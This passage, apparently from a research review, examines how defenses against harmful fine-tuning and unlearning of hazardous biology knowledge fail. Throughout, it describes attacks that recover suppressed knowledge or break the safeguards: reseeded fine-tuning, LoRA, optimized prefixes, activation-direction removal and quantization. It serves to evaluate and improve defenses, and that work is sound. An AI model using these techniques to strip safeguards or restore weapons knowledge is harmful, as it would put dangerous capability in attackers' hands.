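min over θ of [ *S*(θ) + λ · ( *H*(θ) − *H*(θ′) ) ], where θ′ = θ − α · ∇*H*(θ) / |∇*H*(θ)|

θ′ is the model after one harmful step of fixed length α. The difference *H*(θ) − *H*(θ′) is what the attacker would gain from the step, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes that gain. For a small α the gain is about α · |∇*H*(θ)|, so in effect Booster flattens the slope of the harmful loss at the released weights. The attacker's first steps then achieve little.

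TAR, short for tamper attack resistance, simulates longer attacks:

min over θ of [ *B*(θ) + λ · average over attacks *a* of *S*(*a*_K(θ)) ]

*a*_K(θ) stands for the weights after *K* steps of attack *a*. The developer runs several kinds of attack, checks how safe the model is along the way, and adjusts the original weights θ so that the same attacks would leave the model safer.

**Coupled gradients (SEAM).** SEAM belongs to the self-destruction group:

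min over θ of [ *S*(θ) + λ · cos( ∇*H*(θ), ∇*B*(θ) ) ]

The cosine is 1 when the harmful and benign gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so training pushes them apart. If an attacker then takes a small step −η∇*H*(θ), the benign loss changes by about −η · ∇*H*(θ) · ∇*B*(θ). When the gradients are opposed, their dot product is negative, so the benign loss rises and the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it learns to give harmful answers.

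These quite different methods all rest on limited assumptions about the attacker. Vaccine covers changes up to size ρ, RepNoise covers the model's activations at release, Booster covers one step, TAR covers the attacks its developers simulated, and SEAM covers the gradients at or near the released weights. Nothing maintains these properties once someone else starts changing the weights.

A rough calculation shows why such a defense should delay harmful fine-tuning more than prevent it. Suppose the defense keeps the model safe for all weights within a distance *r* of the starting weights θ_0, and the harmful gradient in that region is never longer than *G*. Each plain gradient step with learning rate η then moves the weights by at most η*G*, so the attacker needs at least *r*/(η*G*) steps to leave the region. A defense that widens the region or flattens the gradient raises this number, which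 is a real gain. But the attacker chooses η and decides when to stop. For images, the threat model limits the size of a change to ε, so a defense that covers every change up to ε covers the whole problem. A fine-tuning attacker is limited only by the cost of training and the need to end up with a model that still works.

### What changed when others reran the attacks

Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise and TAR because the developers of both had clearly stated which attackers they had in mind. RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers mainly used it to suppress weapons-related knowledge. They tested it against 28 attacks and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

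Qi and colleagues downloaded the developers' released models and attacked them only by fine-tuning, as in the original papers. For TAR, they measured accuracy on a multiple-choice test about hazardous biology. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%, which is roughly what the defended model scored before the attack.

| What changed | RepNoise | TAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random seed, five runs per attack | At two of three learning rates, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as one with no defense | The worst run passed 60% for all three attacks tried; the developers had reported two failed attacks and one that reached about 45% |
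| Training software | With a widely used program, attacks made the model as harmful as one with no defense | Attacks succeeded more reliably |
| Learning-rate schedule | – | An attack that sometimes failed now succeeded consistently |
| Training data | 100 harmless examples largely brought back the harmful answers | Data that the model was supposed to retain largely brought back the accuracy |
| Format of the test questions | – | An early version scored above 45% with no fine-tuning at all |

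The first row poses the biggest problem for the original papers because the attack stayed the same. RepNoise's code presented the training examples in a fixed order and always chose the model's most likely next word, so every run gave an identical result. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published numbers with this setup, but when they shuffled the examples, the results varied widely, and the published numbers fell within the range. The same was true of TAR. The original measurements were therefore accurate, but they are weak evidence of how the defenses hold up against an attacker who can try again. For example, if a single run has a 30% chance of breaking a defense, the chance that at least one of five runs will break it is 83%.

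The schedule matters because TAR seems to work by destabilizing the start of the attacker's training. In the attacks that TAR resisted, the gradients became extremely large in the first few steps and the attacker's loss shot up. Qi and colleagues suspect that these huge updates damaged the model too badly for the attack to recover. Under a schedule that kept early training stable, the loss fell smoothly and the accuracy came back. This looks a lot like the obfuscated gradients of the image defenses, because TAR made the weights that restore accuracy harder to find without eliminating them.

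The results with harmless data point in the same direction. They amount to a relearning test, and both defenses failed it, although their developers had described them as removing or unlearning harmful information. (Filtering such material out of the pretraining data is a different approach, because the model then never learns it.)

Qi and colleagues also object to how TAR's developers averaged their results. The main table gave the average over all 28 attacks, 20 of which were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. The developers had found that LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters, largely broke the defense. But LoRA accounted for only two of the 28 attacks, or 7% of the average, even though an attacker would choose it.

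A later version of TAR fixed the problem with the question format. But it handled harmless biology questions badly, was less useful on a wider range of tasks, and refused some ordinary harmful requests less reliably. So even this fix may have worked partly by making the model worse at biology in general.

The reruns refute the defenses' claimed durability without needing a new kind of attack. But two defenses are a small sample, and RepNoise's developers had already said that high learning rates break it. Qi and colleagues think both methods may still make some attacks harder, and that others may be able to improve them.

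### Seventy-two longer attacks

Qi and colleagues left open whether other defenses would do better and what happens during a long attack. To study both questions, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, SDD, CTRAP and a method adapted from unlearning) to each of four open-weight models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They attacked every defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and attacked the four undefended models in the same way.

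Each attack trained the model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, or full passes, which took 3,375 steps. The researchers saved the model at 21 points during training. At each point, a judge scored its answers to 1,000 harmful prompts from 0 to 1 by how useful they would be to someone with bad intentions, and 600 multiple-choice questions measured its general capability. This applies the budget check from adaptive evaluation to training.

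In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372. Vaccine on Llama-2 shows a typical failure. At the highest learning rate, the model's harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and its capability also rose, from 45% to 54%.

The "all 72" figure counts any increase, and the smallest was only 0.022, so comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. After three epochs on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model ended at 0.528, so it made practically no difference which defense the developer had used, or whether there was one.

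Zloczower and colleagues conclude that in most cases current defenses only delay harmful fine-tuning. Many of the runs may not show even a meaningful delay, since in most of them harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. The experiment doesn't show how long the delay is, because the early measurements were taken while the learning rate was still rising, on a schedule meant for the whole run. An attacker who planned a short attack would use a different schedule and might need fewer steps.

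In some runs, the attack also made the model less useful to the attacker. With CTRAP, a self-destruction defense, Zephyr's harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 at the highest learning rate, while its capability fell from 57% to 50%, so the model was damaged but still usable. VAA, an anchoring defense, came closer to self-destruction on Qwen3. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then dropped to 0.241, and capability fell from 46% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

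The one clear exception is VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at all three learning rates. But VAA had already made the model much less capable before the attack began. The defended Zephyr started with a capability of 43%, compared with 66% for the undefended one, and ended at 38% at the highest learning rate. Since the judge scores how useful an answer is, some of the low harmfulness may reflect a weaker model. I think this result is worth following up, but I wouldn't call VAA a working defense, particularly since it did not hold in the same way on Qwen3.

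The study has several limits. Each run used a single seed, and the three learning rates are different attacks, so we can't use them to estimate how much results vary by chance. All the attacks used one dataset and one training objective. They were also limited to three epochs, so VAA on Zephyr might fail in a longer attack. The researchers used the defense developers' code but had to adapt it, most heavily for the unlearning method, which they retrained for a different task. They chose the settings for four of the defenses partly with the same 600 questions they later used to report capability. None of the six defenses follows RepNoise's template, so the evidence on that template comes from Qi and colleagues.

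The first version of the paper, from May 2026, had a different title and made a broader claim. The October version limits the conclusion to most cases, and its abstract states that the defenses "are not equally weak".

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that safeguards that developers had tested only against fine-tuning also failed against simpler attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

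### Tuning the attack as carefully as the defense

Zloczower and colleagues varied the length of one attack, while Hossain and colleagues varied the kind of attack and its settings. Hossain's team wrote their own versions of seven defenses, including Booster, SDD, TAR and T-Vaccine (a variant of Vaccine that protects only some layers), and applied each to three models. For each attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a hard general-knowledge test. Without that limit, an attack could get a high harmfulness score even if it had made the model useless.

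Booster, SDD and two other defenses ended within 0.04 of the undefended model on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, averaged over the malicious attacks and measured on the same 0 to 1 scale but with different prompts. Zloczower and colleagues also included Booster and SDD among the six defenses they tested. Two teams using different code and attacks found that these two defenses make little difference against a determined attacker, which is better evidence than either study alone. TAR did slightly better on one of the three models, lowering the average from 0.85 to 0.79, and had no effect on the other two.

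Two defenses, T-Vaccine and CTRL, cut the Llama models' scores on the general-knowledge test from between 38% and 46% to between 7% and 9%, yet harmfulness after the attacks stayed at 0.70 or more. The TAR model that the original developers released lowered worst-case harmfulness by 0.12, but before any attack it scored about 18% on the general-knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

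Hossain and colleagues also searched for the best defense settings for Booster and a version of TAR, to check whether poor settings explained the defenses' failure. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was still at least 0.82 in every case.

The results were different under a weak attack, limited to 64 training steps on data of which only 2% was harmful. With tuned settings, Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. The version of TAR tested cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Several of the defenses were designed for roughly this situation, in which a customer's training data happens to contain some harmful examples and the company controls how long training runs.

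I think the fairest summary so far is that some defenses can help a company that runs a fine-tuning service, at least on some models, but give almost no protection to an open-weight model, where the attacker decides how much of the data is harmful and when to stop training. Presenting a result from the first setting as protection for open weights changes the threat model without acknowledging the change.

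### Simulating longer attacks before release

If the trouble is that developers simulate attacks that are too short, they could simulate longer ones. A defense from June 2026 does this. The obstacle is cost, since running hundreds of attack steps for every update of the defense would take far too long. Its developers get around this by reusing each attack. They fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and record how far the weights have moved. Call this displacement δ. They then update the original model up to 1,000 times with the loss

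α · *S*(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · *S*(θ)

The first term trains the model to refuse even after someone has moved its weights by δ, the second trains it to refuse as released, and α balances the two. The researchers then run a new attack on the improved model, compute a new δ and repeat, 15 times in all. Training takes a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training.

The defense was weak when the simulated attack lasted 50 steps. It improved quickly as the attack was lengthened to 300 steps, and more slowly after that. This lends some support to the diagnosis that short simulated attacks are part of the problem.

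In the developers' main test, an attacker fine-tuned a small model for 2,000 steps on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. The attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful questions, was 21%, compared with 51% for a model with only ordinary safety training. The defense kept its advantage when the attacker trained for more steps on the same data, and the developers repeated the main experiments with five seeds. On those two points the defense does better than its predecessors, at least in its developers' own tests.

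The defense works less well when the attacker changes the training settings. At another learning rate, the attack's success rate rose from 21% to 64%, compared with 80% against ordinary safety training. With a different optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, it was 45%. The defense also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, and on a larger model, Llama-3-8B, attacks succeeded 26% to 56% of the time even in the main test. The developers report these weaknesses themselves, which most of the earlier papers did not do.

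This defense passes only part of the tests that the other defenses failed. Its results are weakest near the conditions that Zloczower and colleagues would emphasize most, which are thousands of steps on purely harmful data at several learning rates. Its simulated attacks are longer than TAR's, but they all use the same learning rate and optimizer, and an attacker can use others. The developers propose adding more kinds of attack to the simulation, but TAR's developers already trained against several, and an attack listed in their own results still beat their defense.

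## Does unlearning remove knowledge, and can the tests tell?

Most defenses against harmful fine-tuning leave dangerous knowledge in a model's weights and try to make it hard to recover. Unlearning has the more ambitious aim of removing that knowledge, so that an attacker would have to teach it again from outside sources and a little harmless training would restore nothing. Current methods usually don't remove it completely, at least when the model learned it in pretraining. Measuring how much remains is harder, because some tests can raise a model's score even if it never had the knowledge.

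### Three meanings of unlearning

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, distinguish exact, approximate and heuristic unlearning. Approximate unlearning tolerates a limited difference from a model trained on the retain set alone, which exact unlearning has to match. A common definition borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting individual records. For any set *T* of possible models, it requires that

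P(unlearning gives a model in *T*) ≤ e^ε · P(retraining gives a model in *T*)

and that the same holds with unlearning and retraining exchanged. At ε = 0 this is exact unlearning. At ε = 0.1, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

In heuristic unlearning, the developer wants a model that doesn't produce the unwanted content, and judges success by testing the model's behavior rather than by comparing it with a retrained model. RMU and NPO, the two methods at the center of the dispute over dangerous knowledge, are both heuristic and come with no guarantee, so the case for them depends entirely on the tests.

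### How RMU and NPO work

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, interferes with the model's activations. The developer draws a random vector *u* once and then trains a few of the lower layers on two kinds of text. On forget-set text, training pulls the activations toward a scaled copy of *u*, so the later layers receive noise. On retain-set text, training holds the activations where they were. The loss is

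average over forget text of ‖M_θ(t) − c·u‖² + α · average over retain text of ‖M_θ(t) − M_ref(t)‖²

M_θ(t) and M_ref(t) are the activations at token *t* in the model being trained and in the original model. The constant *c* sets the strength of the noise, and α sets the weight of the retain term. The resulting model works normally until a hazardous term comes up. Its activations are then distorted for the rest of the prompt, and it usually produces gibberish. The loss does not require the stored facts to be removed.

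NPO, negative preference optimization, works on the model's output. Take a question *x* and an answer *y* from the forget set, and let *r* be the probability that the current model gives this answer divided by the probability that the original model gave it. Training starts at *r* = 1 and tries to lower it. After a little algebra, the forget part of the loss is

(2/β) · average over forget set of log(1 + r^β)

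The older method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training and pushes the answer's probability down with a force that never weakens, which tends to wreck the model. In NPO the force is 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where *r* is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. The force starts at 1, as in gradient ascent, and fades as the answer becomes unlikely. Suppose β is 0.1 and each of an answer's 20 tokens has become about a third as likely as before. Then *r* is roughly one in ten billion, r^β is 0.1, and the force has dropped to 0.18. NPO alone still quickly ruined the model when researchers applied it to a subject as broad as hazardous biology, so they added a term that rewards correct answers on the retain set.

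SimNPO, a later variant, removes the comparison with the original model. It replaces *r* with the answer's average probability per token and adds a constant. The force then fades once the answer is improbable, regardless of the probability the original model gave it.

### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers test these methods mainly on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Does the tester teach it first? | Main measurement |
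| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TOFU | Some of 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers | Yes | How probable the model finds a true answer compared with a false one |
| MUSE | News articles and books | Yes | Word-for-word copying, answers to questions, and signs that a text was in the training data |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry | No | Accuracy on 3,668 multiple-choice questions |

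TOFU tests unlearning with profiles of fictional authors, whom no model can know about until a researcher trains it on those profiles. This makes it easy to run the ideal comparison, which is to train a second model on all the profiles except those in the forget set and check whether the unlearned model behaves like it. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is closer to the real problem because models learn its subject matter in pretraining, but it is hard to produce a copy of the same model that never learned it. WMDP's questions have four choices, so a model that has truly forgotten the material should score about 25%, no better than guessing.

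### What comes back

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge from two copies of Zephyr-7B, one altered with RMU and the other with NPO. For comparison, they trained a third copy to refuse questions about hazardous biology, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard safety-training method. The original model answered 64.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. The table gives the accuracy of the three altered models.

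| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal training) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Retraining on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Retraining on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing a direction from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adding an optimized prefix to the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

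The retain-set result is the most informative of the relearning tests. Forget-set examples come from the hazardous material itself, so they might teach the model something relevant. The retain set contains general biology and excludes that material by design, yet ten examples from it brought back nearly everything RMU had apparently removed, and 1,000 fully restored all three models.

RMU also did worse than refusal training under every attack in the table, although unlearning is supposed to offer deeper protection. It held up best in a further test, in which Łucki and colleagues tried to read the answers directly from the model's activations. Their accuracy was 31.8% against RMU and 48.2% against refusal training. NPO did better than both under the attacks in the table, but it lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 58% to 52%, while RMU lowered it only to 57%.

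RMU's developers had reported that GCG, an attack that adds optimized text to the end of a prompt, did not work against their method. Łucki and colleagues moved the text to the beginning and made other changes to suit RMU, and the attack worked. Jailbreak research shows the same pattern when attacks are adapted to the defense. RMU's developers had assumed an attacker who can't see or alter the weights, while all these attacks need that access, at least to prepare them. The results are therefore better evidence about whether the knowledge is still in the weights than about a model behind a company's interface.

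A relearning test always leaves open whether the model remembered something or learned it anew. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test around this question in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They start by defining removal strictly. Suppose a model should forget whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the true answer, θ the original weights and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if the mutual information I(*U*(θ), *Y*) is zero, which means that nobody could get any hint of the year from the unlearned weights. If the year had been 1949 instead, the unlearned weights would differ only by chance.

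Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so the test approximates it in four steps:

1. Collect facts that are independent, so that knowing some of them is no help in guessing the others.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth, which the retraining never mentioned.

The retraining can't have taught the answers to the last fifth of the questions, so if accuracy on them rises well above chance, those answers must have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger used 157 questions in each fifth. They applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, to Llama 3 8B and measured a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the rate was at least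 88% for every method.

That percentage slightly overstates the recovery because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 65%, a model that had forgotten everything would still have a recovery rate of 38% from guessing. A rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 57%, which still recovers about four fifths of the original model's lead over guessing.

Two controls make the result more convincing. In the first, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays and retrained a model that had never seen any of them on four fifths of the list. Even in the best of the settings they tried, its accuracy on the rest was 31.2%, not far above chance. In the second, they trained the birthdays into the first half of a model's layers, to ensure the knowledge was present, and then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays rose from 35% before retraining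 to 83% after it. The test therefore detected hidden knowledge when it was present and almost none when it was absent, which is close to what Mayo means by a severe test.

Deeb and Roger also taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, not far from what guessing would give. Knowledge from a brief fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, though the evidence comes from one dataset. If so, benchmarks that teach the model the forget set first, as TOFU and MUSE do, could make a method look better than it would in practice.

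If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others, so a low score on the test does not prove that the method removed the knowledge. The test also requires facts that are independent of each other, so it cannot be used for skills such as programming.

Unlearned models can also reveal supposedly removed knowledge without any attack. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* that popular benchmarks can make a method look like an advance when it isn't. They found that methods overfit to a benchmark's particular forget and retain questions, and that ordinary changes to those questions can considerably change the measured success. Jai Doshi and Asa Cooper Stickland similarly found that simply rewording the input could raise an unlearned model's score tenfold. Real users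 are unlikely to phrase questions exactly as a benchmark does, so a method that fails when the wording changes is mostly fitted to the benchmark.

### Could the tests be teaching the model?

Feng and colleagues accept that unlearning may be shallow but doubt that the published attacks prove it. An attack that trains a model, or searches for a prompt that makes it answer correctly, might supply information as well as recover what the model retained.

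Their main experiment on retraining uses TOFU, a dataset about invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author, and fine-tuned the small model Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it couldn't have known anything about these authors, but fine-tuning significantly raised its accuracy on the other questions. If this had been a relearning test on an unlearned model, the tester would have concluded that forgotten knowledge had come back.

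The experiment shows that a rise in accuracy is not enough to establish that knowledge survived unlearning, but it does not show what the model learned instead. The model may have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, or learned a feature that the correct options tend to share. With ten questions per author, some of the gain could also come from related facts about the same person, unless the split kept each author's questions together. Each of these would be a fault in the dataset, and Deeb and Roger's random birthdays avoid most of them. A relearning test can therefore answer the objection if it includes a model that never had the knowledge. For WMDP, this could be a model pretrained on filtered data.

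The objection is weaker against Łucki and colleagues' relearning results. Feng and colleagues say five retain-set examples raised the score from 29.9% to 62.4%, but those examples came from the forget set. Ten retain-set examples gave almost the same score, so the correction changes little. Ten passages of general biology could hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand questions about other material. They might have taught the model a useful habit, but it would be a coincidence if that habit brought RMU's score so close to the original 64.4%.

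#### The estimate of what a prefix can hold

For the optimized prefix, Feng and colleagues offer a calculation. Choosing one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. The biology test has about 1,300 questions, and the prefix raised accuracy to about 55%, so the correct answers amount to

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

The prefix was 100 tokens long, and the model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so the prefix can hold

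100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

By this estimate, the prefix is just large enough to store all the answers the model got right. Feng and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the prefix reactivated old knowledge or supplied new knowledge.

The first figure is too high because a model gets a quarter of the answers right by guessing. Reaching 55% accuracy on four equally likely options takes at least about 0.29 bits of information per question, or roughly 380 bits in total. The prefix can hold about four times that much, so on capacity alone, the case for injection is stronger than Feng and colleagues make it.

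But a prefix's capacity is only an upper limit on the information it carries. Łucki and colleagues optimized their prefix on six questions, whose correct letters amount to 12 bits. Any information about the other answers had to come from somewhere else, and the obvious source is the unlearned model, where the test is meant to find it.

The original model, which knows the answers, is another possible source of them, because the search also favors prefixes that make the unlearned model's activations resemble the original's. But the search compares activations on the training questions, so it is hard to see how this would supply the answers to more than 1,200 others.

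A prefix optimized on six questions could still give a model a habit, such as a better way of choosing a letter. Feng and colleagues' own test suggests something like this can happen. They trained a copy of the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the biology questions until it had memorized them. Using seven questions, they optimized a prefix on the copy, then used it with the original, which had never undergone unlearning. The original's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

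They interpret the rise as injected knowledge. It could equally mean that the small model knew more than its first score showed and that the prefix helped it choose the right letter. Training the copy on a shuffled answer key could separate these explanations. The original model should start giving the shuffled answers if prefixes carry answers, but not if they only help it use what it knows. In either case, a tester needs to try the same kind of prefix on a model that has not undergone unlearning, and Łucki and colleagues report no such result.

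#### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

Feng and colleagues have better evidence for another objection, about the format of the questions. Most WMDP scores come from checking which of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability. With the optimized prefix, the RMU model scored 53.9% this way but only 26.3% when Feng and colleagues scored the answers it wrote out. Retraining also restored much more accuracy when the model picked letters than when they compared the probabilities of the full answers, especially after NPO.

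These results are compatible with Łucki and colleagues' claim that the knowledge is still in the weights, because a model needs some information to pick the right letter so often. But they weaken the claim that an attacker can get useful help from the model. Łucki and colleagues also noticed that their best prefixes restored the model's ability to choose correct options but didn't always restore its ability to hold a conversation.

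A tester who retrains a model on text in only one format may also wrongly conclude that unlearning removed the knowledge. Feng and colleagues applied NPO with multiple-choice questions and RMU with full documents, then retrained each model on both kinds of text. The models generally recovered the knowledge from fewer examples when the retraining text had the same format as the unlearning text. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results in several formats, along with an estimate of how much information each attack could add.

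### Testing the measurements themselves

Researchers can check doubtful measurements by trying them on models that they know have or haven't learned certain facts. *OpenUnlearning* does this for 12 measurements, using TOFU and a small Llama model. The researchers trained 30 models on the facts in the forget set, some with reworded answers or long biographies in place of the questions. They trained another 30 without those facts, some on wrong answers or on biographies of real celebrities. A good measurement of knowledge should give higher scores to the models that know the facts, however they learned them.

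The faithfulness score is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect measurement gives 1.

The robustness score combines two stress tests on unlearned models. In the relearning test, the researchers retrain an unlearned model on the forget set and do the same to a model that never saw it. Both will learn the facts, so only the difference in speed matters:

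R = min( rise in the never-taught model's score / rise in the unlearned model's score, 1 )

If the never-taught model gains 0.3 and the unlearned model gains 0.6, R is 0.5. The unlearned model regained the facts faster than the never-taught model learned them, so its low score before retraining was misleading. This comparison addresses the objection that retraining itself teaches the facts.

The other stress test uses quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory:

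Q = min( score before rounding / score after rounding, 1 )

Rounding adds no facts about anyone, so if a measurement detects more knowledge afterward, it must have missed some before. The robustness score is the harmonic mean of R and Q, 2RQ/(R + Q), which is low if either is low. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness.

| Measurement | What it measures | Faithfulness | Relearning | Quantization | Overall |
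| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction Strength | How little of an answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest exactly | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Exact Memorization | Share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Truth Ratio | Probability of a true answer relative to a false one | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | Overlap in wording between the model's answer and the reference | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
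| MinK++ | Whether an outsider can tell that a text was in the training data | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Extraction Strength ranked first. If a model can complete a 20-token answer after seeing five tokens, its Extraction Strength is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. Another group had also favored this measurement in an earlier comparison of four. TOFU's main measurement, the Truth Ratio, was the most faithful but did poorly in the relearning test. These scores come from one small model and facts it learned by fine-tuning, so Extraction Strength may not be the best choice for hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining.

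#### How the scoring rule picks the winner

*OpenUnlearning* also ranks eight methods on TOFU, after trying 27 combinations of settings for each. The main ranking uses the harmonic mean of three scores. The forgetting score is high when the model shows little knowledge of the forget set, the privacy score when it behaves like a retrained model in tests of whether a text was in the training data, and the utility score when it still does well at everything else. A second ranking leaves out privacy.

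| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall with privacy | Overall without privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

When the formula includes privacy, SimNPO and RMU are practically tied at the top, and NPO is far behind. When the same models are ranked without privacy, NPO overtakes both, and GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, goes from last place to first.

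The bottom row explains the reversal. A model never trained on the forget set scores only 0.31 for forgetting, because it can still guess some answers and rate true statements as plausible. Its overall score without privacy works out to 0.47 (the paper prints 0.58 again, apparently carried over from the main ranking). GradDiff's 0.87 is higher than this score for perfect unlearning, so the second rule favors a model that shows less knowledge of the forget set than one never trained on it. An outsider can infer from this gap that the developer removed something, which is why the privacy score penalizes it.

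Even the main ranking may be unfair to NPO. The researchers chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, because a developer would not normally have a retrained model to compare with. This favors settings that cause too much forgetting, which the privacy score then penalizes.

Neither rule is right for every purpose. Someone who wants a person's records deleted should care how close the model is to one retrained without them, since exact and approximate unlearning are defined by that comparison. A developer who wants to remove weapons knowledge has less reason to mind if the model knows too little about weapons, as long as it still knows ordinary biology. A paper that reports only that its method ranks first on TOFU leaves out which rule it used, even though that choice decided the ranking.

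### The benchmarks of 2026

Newer benchmarks respond to several of these complaints. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for forgotten facts with indirect questions. An unlearned model may fail to give Tom Cruise's nationality but still correctly name the continent his country is on. The questions have six logical structures. One chains facts together, as in this example, while others require eliminating alternatives or reasoning backward from something false. The paper tries these questions on six unlearning methods and three models.

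Forget quality here is 1 minus the ratio of the unlearned model's accuracy to the original model's, so 100% means the unlearned model gets no answers right. With Llama-3.1-8B, a method that subtracts a "task vector" from the weights scored 63.5% on chained questions but only 27.6% on backward ones. With some other methods, accuracy on certain structures was higher after unlearning than before.

Qian and colleagues also chose recovery attacks that add no new facts, including quantization, which rounds the model's weights. After rounding, the NPO version of the largest model correctly answered about 87% of the questions that unlearning had seemed to suppress. This is probably because, when unlearning moves a weight by less than one rounding step, rounding can return it to the value it would have had without unlearning. The attack is unlikely to have taught the model the answers, because it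 uses no examples and no optimized prompt.

No method in the study combined forgetting, resistance to recovery and usefulness. On one dataset, PALU scored 93% for forgetting and 87% for resistance with Llama, but it halved the model's score on a reasoning test. RMU kept 99% of the reasoning score but failed at forgetting and resistance. Language models wrote the questions and judged the answers, which may have introduced errors. The study covers ordinary facts and the Harry Potter books, not dangerous knowledge.

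*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) is the broadest recent comparison of methods for removing dangerous knowledge. It applied 12 methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had each resulting model write out its answers to WMDP's biology questions. The original model's answers contained the correct fact 70% of the time. After unlearning, the figure was 38% for ELM (which steers the model toward the answers of a novice), 16% for RMU and 2% for NPO. RMU and NPO look about equally good on multiple-choice accuracy, which doesn't show the difference in their written answers.

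NPO's 2% is less impressive than it sounds. The NPO model repeated a meaningless string when asked about RNA viruses. Across the study, NPO damaged models' ability to follow instructions and solve written arithmetic problems much more than RMU did. RMU gave the best balance of forgetting and usefulness before any attack.

The ranking changed again under retraining. When Fan and colleagues retrained the models on the forget set, NPO-type methods generally held up better than RMU. When they trained the models on unrelated tasks such as arithmetic, RMU held up better than NPO, as measured by multiple-choice accuracy. Measures to resist retraining helped in most cases but usually made the models somewhat less useful.

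Quantization shows why one benchmark can't stand in for another. On MUSE's books, rounding the NPO model's weights to 4 bits raised its score for forgotten knowledge from 2.1 to 30.3. On WMDP, the same rounding left NPO's accuracy at 28%. Researchers who used only one of these benchmarks would reach opposite conclusions about whether NPO withstands quantization, depending on which they chose.

### Is better measurement itself progress?

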